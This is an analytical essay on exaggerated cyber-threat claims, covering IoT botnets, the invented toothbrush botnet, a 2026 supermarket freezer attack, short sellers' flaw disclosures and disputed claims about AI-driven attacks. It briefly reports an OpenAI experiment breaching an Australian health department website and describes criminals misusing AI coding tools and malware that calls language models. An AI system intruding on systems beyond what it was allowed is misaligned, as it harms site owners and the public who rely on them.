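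In September 2016 Mirai's operators attacked the website of Brian Krebs, an American journalist who investigates cybercriminals. The attack reached about 620 gigabits per second, one of the largest on record at the time. Akamai, which had been protecting the site for free, stopped because of the cost. A few days later Mirai's main author published its code, and other people began building their own botnets.

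One of those botnets attacked Dyn on 21 October. Dyn ran part of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, so Twitter, Netflix and many other sites became hard to reach for parts of the day, even though their own computers were working. American prosecutors later said the attacker, a minor, had been trying to knock Sony's PlayStation network offline. The following month, a failed attempt to infect Deutsche Telekom's routers with a version of Mirai crashed them, cutting off about 900,000 German customers.

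Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, who created Mirai when they were in their early twenties or younger, pleaded guilty in 2017. Jha and White ran a small company that sold protection against denial-of-service attacks. Krebs reported that they attacked organisations and then either demanded money to stop or offered to protect them, which goes well beyond threat inflation.

Mirai showed that criminals would bother to hijack cameras and routers, but its effects were milder than many people had feared. In November 2016 Schneier told a House of Representatives hearing that the attack on Dyn had been benign, because it only took down some websites, but that the same weaknesses in cars and medical equipment would endanger lives. He was right that the damage from a weakness like a factory password isn't limited to websites. But criminals can make money by renting out half a million hijacked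 cameras to flood websites, and it is hard to see how they would make money by crashing cars.

### The botnets of 2025 and 2026

Lawmakers acted on the warning about passwords. From 2020, California barred manufacturers from giving every device the same password, and from April 2024, Britain banned default passwords that are easy to guess. These laws did nothing about devices already in people's homes, and attackers could still get in by other means. The Kimwolf botnet spread largely through cheap Android television boxes. Many of the devices it infected were behind home routers, which owners had assumed would keep strangers out.

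On 19 March 2026 the United States, Germany and Canada acted together against Kimwolf and three other botnets (Aisuru, JackSkid and Mossad). Investigators seized internet domains and virtual servers that the operators had used, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), which Mirai had attacked ten years earlier. The US Justice Department said the operators had hijacked more than three million devices worldwide, hundreds of thousands of them in the United States. SecurityWeek's *Aisuru and Kimwolf DDoS Botnets Disrupted in International Operation* lists video recorders, cameras and Wi-Fi routers among the hijacked devices, the same types that Mirai had infected. The total may include devices infected at different times, so it can't be compared directly with Mirai's peak size, which was about a fifth of that.

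Their attacks were much more powerful. Cloudflare, which sells protection against them, measured a 35-second attack in late 2025 at 31.4 terabits per second, about fifty times the traffic that hit Krebs's site in 2016.

Court documents allege that the operators of Aisuru issued more than 200,000 attack commands, those of JackSkid more than 90,000, those of Kimwolf more than 25,000 and those of Mossad more than 1,000. Some attackers demanded money from their victims. But the Justice Department said that some victims had reported tens of thousands of dollars in damage and repairs. Prosecutors announcing a success have every reason to mention the worst harm they know of, so this modest figure is good evidence that a typical attack was a costly nuisance. The figure does not include what other companies spent to avoid becoming victims.

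### Three million toothbrushes

Two years before the Justice Department counted three million hijacked devices, news outlets around the world reported a botnet of three million electric toothbrushes. The story began on 30 January 2024 in the *Aargauer Zeitung*, a Swiss daily. According to SecurityWeek, the article described criminals who infected the toothbrushes and used them to take a Swiss company's website offline for four hours, causing millions of dollars in damage. It added that the example seemed like a Hollywood scenario but "actually happened". The article appeared to rely on a representative of Fortinet, a large security vendor.

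A week later the technology site Tom's Hardware repeated the story in English, and it spread quickly. Many security specialists immediately doubted it, because electric toothbrushes generally connect to a phone by Bluetooth and not directly to the internet, and because nobody could name the victim or produce the malware. 404 Media's *The Viral Smart Toothbrush Botnet Story Is Not Real* reported that Fortinet's researchers had never seen Mirai or any similar botnet target toothbrushes.

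Fortinet blamed the translation, but the claim that the attack really happened was in the original German. Cluley's *Tooth be told* quotes Fortinet's statement that someone had mentioned the toothbrushes in an interview to illustrate a type of attack, and that translations had blurred the hypothetical and the real. Tom's Hardware's *Security firm now says toothbrush DDOS attack didn't happen*, which corrected the site's first story, says several German speakers confirmed the original wording.

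The newspaper blamed Fortinet. In a reply reproduced at cur.at, it said Fortinet had described the attack as real, given details of how long it lasted and roughly how much damage it caused, and withheld the victim's name out of consideration for its customers. The newspaper also said Fortinet had checked the text before publication and had not objected to the statement that the case was real. The newspaper's parent company, CH Media, said Fortinet had not asked for a correction.

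Neither side published a recording, so outsiders cannot tell whether a Fortinet employee invented a case or a reporter misunderstood an example. If the newspaper's account of how the story was checked is accurate, Fortinet at least failed to stop a false story that helped its business. Hundreds of outlets then repeated it without finding anyone who had seen the attack. The correction was quick, and much of the pressure for it came from security professionals, who would have gained from the public's fear by keeping quiet.

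The toothbrush and the refrigerator became famous because they made better headlines than infected video recorders, which were doing the damage. A reader who remembered only the gadgets would have been wrong about both stories, but would still have had good reason to worry about connected devices.

### The attack on French supermarkets

Twelve years after the spam story, hackers did attack refrigerators. Commercial freezers regularly warm up briefly to melt the frost on their coils. On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, attackers made freezers in French supermarkets defrost continuously and set the target temperature to 50°C, according to Xinhua's *French FM blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket cyberattack* (2026). The attack affected about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets. CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), a report by French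 government agencies, adds that fires broke out in at least 15 cases. It also lists small butchers' shops, a slaughterhouse and food factories among the victims, and links the same attackers to moderate effects on equipment at some small hydroelectric plants.

Estimates of the cost vary widely. Intermarché, one of the chains, reported losses of "tens of millions of euros" in a day (Associated Press, *French cybersecurity authority warns attack may be ongoing*, 2026), while the broadcaster BFMTV put the total at several million. *French Supermarket Hack Exposes Cyber Vulnerabilities in Retail* (Parker, Che and Meddings, 2026) describes an Intermarché manager in Normandy who threw away €3,000 worth of food and had the equipment running again the same day. If that loss were typical, 700 shops would have lost about €2.1 million. Large stores must have lost more, and Intermarché may have counted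 missed sales, but one store's loss is not enough to tell which estimate is closer.

The finance minister, Roland Lescure, said France's food supply was not at risk, but described the attack as a wake-up call. During a separate incident in the Netherlands, a supermarket group shut down some of its systems as a precaution, which halted home deliveries. The Dutch cybersecurity centre saw no reason to think the incidents were connected.

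Security researchers had warned about this kind of equipment. *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (Martin, 2026) reports that BFMTV identified the affected controllers as products of the Danish manufacturer Danfoss and said the attackers had targeted older versions of its software. In 2025 the American government published an advisory about three flaws in Danfoss refrigeration controllers. Researchers at Claroty, which sells protection for industrial equipment, then showed that an attacker could turn off the cooling while the controller still gave staff normal readings. They found more than 2,700 such controllers that outsiders could reach online.

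Claroty stood to gain from this warning, but the warning was more useful than most from people with nothing to gain, because it named a product and counted the devices at risk. Investigators have not said whether the attackers used the flaws it described. The most frightening part of Claroty's demonstration does not seem to have happened everywhere, since people monitoring the equipment told the manager in Normandy and another in Paris about the rising temperatures.

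France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, ruled out a sophisticated attack and pointed to elementary security failings, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Frigos de supermarchés piratés*. Analysts cited in *Piratage des réfrigérateurs de supermarchés français* found more than 1,300 control pages that anyone could have reached over the internet for months, 85 per cent of them running outdated software with known flaws. More than half of the exposed pages worldwide were in France. François Deruty, a former ANSSI official, told the Associated Press that people "simply hadn't patched their equipment", and he thought the culprit could be anyone from a foreign government to a disgruntled French student. Although he now works for a security vendor, Sekoia, he didn't portray the attacker as unstoppable.

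### Who attacked the refrigerators

On 2 and 3 November, a second wave of cyberattacks hit refrigeration systems in several other European countries, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Les frigos des supermarchés européens victimes d'une nouvelle vague de cyberattaques*. The next day, two pro-Russian groups, NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest, claimed responsibility in a video. Lazzaroni (2026), in *Deux groupes de hackers prorusses revendiquent les cyberattaques des frigos*, warned that the claim was unproven but noted that both groups had taken an interest in such equipment well before October. Hackers who want attention also gain from being believed, so their claims need checking as much as a vendor's warnings do.

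On 9 November the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had carried out the October attack, which he called "unprecedented in both its scale and its level of aggression". French agencies named a unit called Shahid Kaveh, known online as CyberAv3ngers. The Paris prosecutor's office said the attack fit the unit's usual pattern, including the use of Farsi and of internet addresses linked to devices in Iran. Iran had not commented when Xinhua reported the accusation.

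A careful attacker could fake the language and the addresses. The unit's history is more persuasive. According to CERT-FR, the unit had claimed responsibility for a 2023 campaign against industrial controllers made by the Israeli company Unitronics, and for another in March and April 2026 that hit Israeli refrigeration equipment. The agencies presumably also have unpublished evidence. However, Al-Monitor's *France says Iran behind 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on fridges* (2026) points out that Barrot directly blamed Iran only for the attacks in France, so the pro-Russian groups could still have been behind some of the November attacks.

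If France is right, a foreign state used insecure devices to sabotage shops across the country, which is closer to what Clarke and Knake described than a flood of traffic against a website. But the damage was far smaller than what they described. Shops lost stock and some had fires, but more than nine in ten French supermarkets were not affected.

### The suggestion that AI agents did it

Before France blamed Iran, some commentators had linked the attack to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, wrote on 22 October that agents "may have" facilitated it. He listed it with other recent incidents to argue that a predicted "perfect storm in cybersecurity" had arrived and that governments needed to regulate more than the most advanced models. An earlier Associated Press story reported that it was unclear whether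 the attack involved AI, and quoted Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, who raised the possibility that an AI company's experiment had caused it.

Lawson (2026) objected to Marcus's post the next day in *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, arguing that it used the same tactics he had catalogued in warnings of cyber-doom. His best evidence was that the Wikipedia article Marcus had cited on the attack did not mention AI agents. Lawson also quoted a *Politico* report in which experts thought the hackers had most likely used traditional methods against devices that their owners had needlessly exposed to the internet. Lawson has a reputation for finding exaggeration and asks readers to pay for his newsletter, but anyone could check the Wikipedia article without relying on him.

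His other examples are less convincing. He criticised Chandrasekaran for saying that people should expect more such attacks because of AI, but a confident forecast is not necessarily a rhetorical trick. Chandrasekaran's guess about an experiment also had a precedent, since OpenAI had recently breached an Australian health department website. The mistake was making that guess about an attack that provided no evidence for it. At that stage almost anyone "may have" been involved, as Deruty's remark about a student shows.

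The accusation against Iran makes an accidental attack by an AI company very unlikely. It leaves open whether the hackers used AI, because investigators identified a culprit and a pattern of attack but did not publish a full account of the tools. The hackers may have used AI to find controllers or write code, as many programmers now would, but they did not need it. In 2016 Mirai could already find and take over badly protected devices without AI, and many of the French control pages had been open to anyone for months.

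## Researchers who bet against the companies they warned about

Claroty could profit from its warning about refrigeration controllers only if some worried shopkeepers became customers. In 2016 another security firm, MedSec, found a faster way to profit by sharing its research on heart implants with an investment firm, Muddy Waters, which bet that the manufacturer's share price would fall. Insurance Journal's *St. Jude Files Suit in Minnesota over Heart Device Allegations* (2016) explains that in such a bet, known as short selling, the short seller borrows shares and sells them, buys them back after the price drops, returns them to the lender and keeps the difference. A short seller therefore needs the stock market to react, while a vendor can profit from a warning that only a few customers believe.

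### The warning about St. Jude's heart implants

St. Jude Medical, based in Minnesota, made pacemakers, which keep a heart beating at the right rate, and implantable defibrillators, which can also deliver a strong shock to correct a dangerous rhythm. A monitor in the patient's home collected data from the implant by radio and sent it to the doctor. MedSec had almost finished comparing the main manufacturers' devices when it approached Muddy Waters, an investment firm. Muddy Waters agreed to pay MedSec a licensing fee and a share of any profits, according to The Fiscal Times. St. Jude also had a lot of money at stake, because it had agreed in April to sell itself to Abbott Laboratories for $25 billion.

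Muddy Waters published its report on St. Jude Medical on 25 August 2016. The text, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Muddy Waters Is Short St. Jude Medical, Inc. (STJ)*, describes one attack that made the company's implants malfunction and another that drained their batteries. Muddy Waters wrote that "low level hackers" could apparently exploit the main weaknesses and that St. Jude should recall the devices. It saw a strong possibility that the company would lose almost half its revenue for about two years. It also disclosed that it was betting against St. Jude and said it knew of no imminent threat to patients.

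The shares fell by as much as 10 per cent that day and closed about 5 per cent lower (Pressman, 2016, *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say*). St. Jude called the report false and misleading, and said that most of it concerned older versions of the home monitor. On 7 September the company sued Muddy Waters, MedSec and three of their executives. By then the share price had recovered slightly but was still lower than before the report (Asian Hospital & Healthcare Management, 2016).

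### What outside tests and regulators found

The first independent check undercut Muddy Waters' evidence. On 30 August researchers at the University of Michigan examined a screenshot of error messages that the firm had published as proof of a successful "crash" attack. The university's *Holes found in report on St. Jude medical device security* (2016) reports that they got the same messages from a healthy defibrillator whose wires were not connected to anything. Like Proofpoint's evidence about the refrigerator, the screenshot was consistent with both an attack and an innocent explanation. Kevin Fu, one of the researchers, called Muddy Waters' report inconclusive rather than false. Fu had co-founded a medical device security start-up, but the team had no financial relationship with St. Jude, MedSec or Muddy Waters.

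Muddy Waters' lawyers then hired experts through the security firm Bishop Fox. TimesLIVE's *Hired experts back claims St. Jude heart devices can be hacked* (2016) reports that Muddy Waters filed their 53-page report in court on 24 October. The experts concluded that the claims were "by and large, accurate". A cryptographer on the team later wrote in Cryptography Engineering's *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical* that the team had watched MedSec make a defibrillator deliver shocks without authorisation, confirmed the shocks with a meter, and then repeated the demonstration on its own in less than three hours.

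Muddy Waters had paid for this result, but on 9 January 2017 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, announced that the home monitor had a security flaw. CISA's *St. Jude Merlin@home Transmitter Vulnerability (Update A)* (2017), a government advisory issued the same day and later updated, credits MedSec with the discovery. It adds that St. Jude, which was still suing MedSec, had validated the flaw and written new software to deal with it.

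The implants themselves took longer to fix. In late August 2017 Abbott, which now owned St. Jude, recalled about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States to update their firmware, or built-in software (Mezher 2017, *Abbott Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers for Cybersecurity Patch*). The worldwide figure was 745,000, according to SC Magazine's *Abbott Laboratories securing vulnerable pacemakers with firmware and software updates*. In April 2018 Abbott released an update for its defibrillators. Patients had more than 350,000 of them (JD Supra). Abbott had settled the lawsuit by then.

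MedSec was therefore right that the implants had serious flaws. Muddy Waters was also right about devices that coordinate the heart's chambers, which MedSec had not tested. It assumed they were vulnerable because they worked with the same home monitors, and CISA included such devices in its April 2018 advisory. The government advisories also confirmed that an attacker could drain batteries, but they do not list the "crash" attack as a separate flaw, so Michigan's objection to that evidence still stands.

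### How large the danger to patients was

Regulators described the danger in much milder terms than Muddy Waters did. Health Data Management's *FDA finds St. Jude Medical cardiac devices can be hacked* reports that in January 2017 the FDA knew of no patient harmed by an attacker and judged that the implants' benefits outweighed the security risks. There were still no known cases when the pacemaker recall began. CISA's advisories state that an attacker would need a high level of skill, whereas Muddy Waters had written of low-level hackers. Bishop Fox's quick success does not settle that disagreement, because its team members were experts using software that MedSec had already written.

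Muddy Waters also wrote that attackers could in theory strike on a very large scale. The cryptographer on Bishop Fox's team, who had confirmed MedSec's most serious claim, called a mass attack "strictly hypothetical" because MedSec had not found a flaw that would let anyone take over the home monitors remotely. He thought an attack on an individual patient was not very likely either, but that the possible harm was terrible enough to justify concern.

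The financial forecast was further off. RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, pointed out that when regulators confirmed the first flaw, St. Jude had neither recalled the devices nor stopped selling them. There was eventually a recall, but not the kind Muddy Waters had described. Patients needed a clinic visit of about three minutes, and neither the FDA nor Abbott advised replacing the implants, according to the American Hospital Association (2017).

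Some of the advice in the Muddy Waters report could have harmed patients. It quoted Hemal Nayak, a cardiologist on MedSec's board, who was telling patients to unplug their home monitors. Thomas Crawford, a cardiologist on the Michigan team, replied that home monitoring prevented some medical problems and that some studies had linked it to fewer deaths. St. Jude later sent a security update automatically to monitors that were switched on and connected, so patients who had unplugged theirs for good would have missed it. Muddy Waters also urged St. Jude to disable the implants' radio link immediately. In 2018 Abbott's medical advisers considered doing this for older defibrillators that could not be updated, and judged it a bad idea for most patients.

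According to CISA, even an update to repair the flaw could make a pacemaker lose its settings or, in the worst case, stop working, so Abbott's advisers suggested that patients who depended on their pacemakers get the update where backup equipment was available. Doctors had to weigh this risk against the chance of an attack that nobody was known to have attempted. Exaggerating that chance could lead them to choose the wrong treatment, even though the flaw was real.

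### CTS Labs and AMD

On 12 March 2018 CTS Labs, an Israeli firm founded the year before, told the chip maker AMD that it had found 13 security flaws in AMD's products, and it announced them publicly less than 24 hours later. Researchers typically give a manufacturer 90 days before going public, according to CyberScoop's *What's worse?*. CTS had prepared a website with professional videos and had already briefed some journalists. In a legal notice on the site, the firm said it might have "an economic interest in the performance of the securities" of the companies it wrote about. One of its founders, Yaron Luk-Zilberman, was also listed as president of a hedge fund.

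The same day, the short seller Viceroy Research published what it called an obituary for AMD, which valued the company at "$0.00" and predicted bankruptcy. Viceroy admitted that it had bet against the shares, but said an anonymous source had sent it CTS's findings the week before. Viceroy and CTS denied working together, and Motherboard found no evidence that they had. Short selling of AMD had risen by about 15 million shares over the previous two trading days, according to a Reuters story in Computerworld, *Security firm says it has found AMD chip flaws*. Viceroy's bet might explain part of that rise. Unlike MedSec's deal, CTS's own profit is only suspected, because CTS would not name its client.

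AMD's shares rose slightly on the day of the announcement (Axios' *AMD chip flaw disclosure report met with industry skepticism* (2018)). Later that year they closed above $25, more than twice their price in March and the highest in 12 years, according to TechPowerUp.

But the flaws were real. CTS had paid the American security firm Trail of Bits $16,000 to check them before the announcement. In *Our Interesting Call with CTS-Labs* (Cutress, 2018), CTS's chief executive, Ido Li On, said the firm's staff reproduced every result from written instructions, without talking to CTS. On 20 March AMD confirmed the flaws and promised to fix them within weeks, according to *AMD Confirms CTS-Labs Exploits* (Cutress, 2018). AMD's confirmation was more persuasive than another paid check would have been, because it was a claim against interest, meaning a statement that harms the speaker if people believe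 it.

AMD stressed that an attacker would first need administrator access, which lets someone install programs and change any setting on a computer. A person with that access can already do enormous damage. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, mocked the announcement as a warning that replacing a computer's basic software with an evil version might cause a security problem (Dark Reading's *AMD Processor Flaws Real, But Limited*).

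CTS-Labs replied that AMD was playing the flaws down. This was a good answer, because AMD had built a separate security processor into its chips partly to keep some secrets even from administrators, so it could hardly say that administrators were entitled to everything. Trail of Bits' *"AMD Flaws" Technical Summary* (2018) explained that malicious code could survive a reinstall of the operating system and would be invisible to typical security products. Firmware Security's *more on amdflaws.com* (2018) quotes the security researcher Matthew Garrett, who said it would be a mistake to dismiss the flaws as entirely overhyped.

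The flaws could therefore make a break-in worse, but they did not help anyone break in. Trail of Bits saw no immediate risk for most users, and thought that most attackers could not build the necessary tools even with full details. That assessment does not fit the claim that this was probably "as bad as it gets in the world of security", which Li On defended to Cutress. Li On also conceded that the flaws would not much help an attacker who only rented space on a cloud company's server.

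Journalists then made the claim sound worse. CTS had urged people to look more closely at AMD's chips before using them in critical systems "that could potentially put lives at risk". Axios reported this as a claim that the flaws themselves could put lives at risk.

### What replication could settle

Outside checks could show whether the flaws existed, whatever the discoverer's motive, because anyone with the same equipment and instructions should get the same result regardless of who is paying. Trail of Bits needed less than a week for its check, and several other experts confirmed the AMD flaws within days of the announcement, according to Security Boulevard's *AMD Confirms Chip Flaws, Promises Fixes Soon* (2018).

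Laboratory tests of a device cannot establish the size of the danger. For the implants, that depends on how many people would want to attack a heart patient, how many of them have the skill, and whether they have easier ways to do harm. Doctors also need to know what patients would lose by giving up the device, and the FDA used medical evidence to answer that question. The lack of known victims was only slightly reassuring about attackers, because doctors might mistake an attack for an ordinary malfunction.

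Ilia Luk-Zilberman, CTS's technology chief, wrote in *Response to the amdflaws publication* that the firm should have hired five outside validators to remove any doubt. Four more validators would have made the flaws harder to deny, but would not have supported CTS's view of the danger. The one validator it did hire publicly disagreed with that view.

Replication also cannot correct for the choice of target. CTS found some of the flaws in chips made by another company, ASMedia, and Cutress noted that tens of millions of computers with processors from Intel, AMD's main rival, also contained ASMedia chips. CTS named its website after AMD alone. Even if every finding on the site was accurate, readers could wrongly conclude that buying from Intel would avoid such problems. MedSec did better here because it had compared several manufacturers before singling out St. Jude.

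### Whether researchers should profit this way

St. Jude accused its critics of trying to profit by frightening patients and their caregivers (Lincoln Daily News). MedSec had a financial reason to do so, because its share of the profits depended on how far the stock fell and was not tied to making anyone safer. A bounty pays for the flaw itself. Publicising a flaw before a fix exists can also alert criminals. A manager at HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes, told SecurityWeek that CTS's short notice "stood to do more harm than good". Both firms withheld the technical details, which reduced that danger but made their claims harder to check.

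Defenders of this practice argue that manufacturers ignore bad news when they can, and that somebody has to pay for the research. Muddy Waters said it had bypassed St. Jude because the company's devices still had serious weaknesses after the Department of Homeland Security investigated them in 2014.

The FDA later found better evidence for this defence. In April 2017 it sent Abbott a warning letter about an inspection of a former St. Jude factory (FDA's *Abbott (St Jude Medical Inc.) MARCS-CMS 519686*, 2017). An outside security assessment that St. Jude commissioned in 2014 had found several risks that the company did not adequately control. St. Jude failed to reflect those findings accurately in its own ratings, which put the risks at an acceptable level. But within four months of Muddy Waters publishing its report, St. Jude began releasing new software for the home monitor, moving so fast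 that the FDA criticised it for skipping steps in its own safety procedures.

The letter also describes a deadlier problem, unrelated to hacking. Some defibrillator batteries ran down too early, and a patient had died. St. Jude nevertheless told its medical advisers that the defect had caused no serious injuries or deaths, and it kept distributing devices with those batteries until October 2016. A company that did this might well have ignored a private message from MedSec too.

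This shows that publicity worked on St. Jude, but not that the publicity had to come from a short seller. Trail of Bits had advised CTS to go through a CERT, a response team that passes reports of flaws to manufacturers and coordinates their publication. MedSec could have gone through one too, and published later if St. Jude did nothing. But it would have earned less, and someone had to pay for the months of work spent examining the implants.

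CTS had a weaker defence, because it didn't give AMD time to show whether it would act on the findings. Ilia Luk-Zilberman argued that secrecy leaves customers using a faulty product without knowing it, and the firm expected repairs to take many months. But a Google researcher had found a similar flaw in AMD's security processor in September 2017. By Li On's own account, AMD had issued a patch for that flaw by mid-January, although computer makers still had to test and distribute it.

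Alex Stamos, then Facebook's chief security officer, warned against a future in which short selling drove security research. Adrian Sanabria, a former industry analyst, doubted this would happen, because security flaws seldom move share prices for long. Intel's shares fell by 9 per cent after researchers revealed serious flaws in its processors in January 2018, but recovered within weeks.

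## Two claims about AI-driven attacks, 2025 and 2026

MedSec and CTS Labs announced flaws that others could reproduce in a laboratory. In April 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a security vendor claimed that AI was behind four in five ransomware attacks, which was much harder to check. A year later, security executives and AI companies warned that AI was finding software flaws faster than anyone could repair them. They had at least as much to gain as those behind the ransomware claim, but outsiders could test much of what they said.

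### How to get to 80 per cent

Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, wrote that in 2023 and 2024 "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". Michael Siegel directs Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research group at MIT's business school, and Sander Zeijlemaker is affiliated with it. The other two authors worked for Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk, and one of them had co-founded the company. The paper recommended AI tools that estimate a company's risk, and cited a Safe blog post about Safe's own product. The MIT group also had a stake, though a smaller one, because it recruits members for its research programme.

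The paper started with 2,811 recorded ransomware attacks. It classed eight criminal groups as "AI-enabled" and added up all their attacks, from LockBit's 815 down to FunkSec's 74, for a total of 2,272, or 80.8 per cent. This method did not require any sign of AI in an individual attack, so if a group had once used a chatbot to translate a ransom note, all its attacks could count as AI-driven.

The evidence that a group used AI was sometimes weak. For Akira, which accounted for 314 attacks, the authors cited a web page whose title said the group was "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025". A forecast for 2025 cannot show what Akira did in 2024. The evidence for FunkSec was better, because the vendor Check Point had described the group as using AI, but FunkSec accounted for only 2.6 per cent of the attacks.

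The numbers are also inconsistent. The 2,811 attacks supposedly happened in 2023 and 2024, but the totals for the eight groups match the paper's own figures for 2024 alone. A later table lists ten groups associated with AI, including two, Play and Medusa, that are missing from the count. Those two carried out 539 attacks in 2024, exactly the difference between the eight groups' 2,272 attacks and the full 2,811. The sample therefore seems to contain only the ten groups' attacks, and counting all ten as AI users would make the figure 100 per cent. The same table lists 117 attacks by RansomHub in 2023, although that group first appeared in February 2024.

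The wording became stronger as people repeated the claim. The body of the paper attributed 80.83 per cent of attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", which roughly describes what it had counted, but the summary described AI as the driver of the attacks themselves. By September 2025, a trade website had published *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025), which said that AI had "powered" the attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical".

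### The objections and the withdrawal

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors ransomware groups, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and its findings "almost complete nonsense". According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), Beaumont complained that the paper gave no evidence for its claim that almost every major group used AI, which he said was untrue of many groups he watched. He also mocked the paper for calling Emotet AI-driven, saying that the malicious program had not existed for years.

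Marcus Hutchins, who became famous for stopping the WannaCry worm in 2017, laughed at the paper's title and even harder at its method. In a post that a reader copied to the forum Hacker News, he objected that the authors counted a group if it was known to use AI "for anything in any capacity", and never explained how they knew. He had tracked many of the groups and said they did not use AI. He added that several had died out before 2023, one of them before the first GPT model existed.

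The eight groups in the count were all active in 2024, so the objection about defunct groups is weaker than it sounds. The defunct groups appear among the paper's examples of what AI-powered ransomware can do. Those examples still damage the paper's credibility, because it even presents WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017, as AI-powered attacks. Beaumont and Hutchins gain attention by debunking other people's work, and outsiders cannot check what the two men saw while watching criminals. But their main objection is to the paper's method, which anyone can check by reading the paper.

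MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel said its main points were that criminals were using AI more, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare. These points are sensible, but the paper had claimed to have already measured criminals' use of AI. MIT Sloan also rewrote its own article about the research. The new version, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, warns that attackers regularly use AI but gives no percentage. In May 2026, its editor's note still said that the paper was being updated.

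Although the number was worthless, criminals were using AI. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a criminal had used its programming tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and to help decide what to steal and how to word the ransom demands. But *Beyond the Hype*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that AI "is not (yet) fundamentally reinventing cybercrime", because criminals usually change their methods when they lose an old source of income rather than when a new technology arrives.

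### The ransomware that came from a university

Also in August 2025, the Slovak vendor ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Instead of finished attack code, the program carried written instructions for a freely available OpenAI language model, which wrote scripts as the program ran to search, copy and encrypt the victim's files. ESET had found samples on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for testing. In its press release, ESET called PromptLock a proof of concept but insisted that "the threat it represents is very real". On its research blog, it stated more plainly that nobody had seen the program in an attack. A team at New York University (NYU) then recognised the program as its own prototype. According to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed 'PromptLock'*, the researchers had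 uploaded it while testing it. Their paper, *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), acknowledges that the prototype had no means of spreading through a network and no advanced way to avoid detection.

ESET added the program's origin to its post but stood by the word "first". Its mistake was much smaller than MIT's, because it had suspected from the start that the program was unfinished or experimental. NYU also benefited from the confusion. Md Raz, the paper's lead author, called the upload "a stroke of luck", because the impression that criminals were already using the program had brought so much coverage. Criminals did later use similar methods. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* reports that Google's analysts found real attacks using malware that relied on language models while it ran.

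### Who gave the warnings of 2026

The warnings of 2026 were about AI that finds software flaws and writes exploits, the programs that use those flaws to break in. In March, three well-known security professionals discussed this at the RSA Conference in San Francisco, a trade fair where almost every vendor was advertising AI. *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026) reports that they expected two or three years of unprecedented upheaval because AI was discovering flaws much faster than defenders could fix them.

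Kevin Mandia had founded Armadin, a company whose AI agents break into networks on their own. He predicted "a perfect storm for offense over the next year or two", and said Armadin's agents could get past security software in under an hour. His evidence for the danger also advertised his product. Alex Stamos, who had warned in 2018 against letting short sellers drive security research, was now security chief at Corridor, a start-up that sells protection for AI-written software. Morgan Adamski, formerly executive director of U.S. Cyber Command, had joined the consultancy PwC, which advises companies on cyber risk.

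Stamos made the most precise predictions, and they were easier to check than anything Panetta said in 2012. He thought AI might produce sophisticated exploits on demand in "maybe six months or a year". He said it might match EternalBlue within a year. EternalBlue is an exploit that the National Security Agency (NSA) developed and lost, and that attackers then used in WannaCry and NotPetya. He also said that every 19-year-old in St Petersburg would have the abilities of an elite researcher once freely available Chinese models caught up with the American ones.

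On 7 April, eleven days after Otto's article, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not release the model to the public. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a scheme for finding and fixing flaws in important software before attackers could use them. According to The Next Web (2026), the model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers in major operating systems and browsers. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a disputed claim about botnets in 2026.

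Although holding back a product costs a company sales, the warning could also serve Anthropic's interests. Calling a model too dangerous to release also praises it, and Anthropic was offering the model to some of the world's largest companies. The announcement also supported Anthropic's longstanding position that powerful AI needs special precautions.

Two more warnings followed. On 23 June an international alliance of intelligence agencies warned that AI models able to overwhelm government and business defences were months away (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*). The agencies sold nothing, but such a danger would strengthen their case for money and powers. On 27 August more than 100 people, including the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed an open letter on OpenAI's website. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders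 warn of "limited window"* reports their warning that there was little time to strengthen defences before attackers used AI against targets such as hospitals. These companies make the technology they were warning about and also sell it to defenders. Many of the signatories had the same interests and had seen the same test results, so the letter amounts to fewer than 100 independent pieces of evidence.

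### The charge of marketing

In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic on a podcast of "fear-based marketing". OpenAI competes with Anthropic and was offering its own security model to vetted users that month. Four months later, OpenAI's leaders joined Anthropic's in signing the open letter.

A more damaging criticism came from Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In May he received the results of a Mythos scan of curl's code, which listed five "confirmed" security flaws. His team judged only one to be real and rated it low severity. Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos had been "primarily marketing". He had no competing model to sell, although he could take some pride in how little the scan had found. He still wrote that AI tools were much better at finding flaws than older automatic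 checkers.

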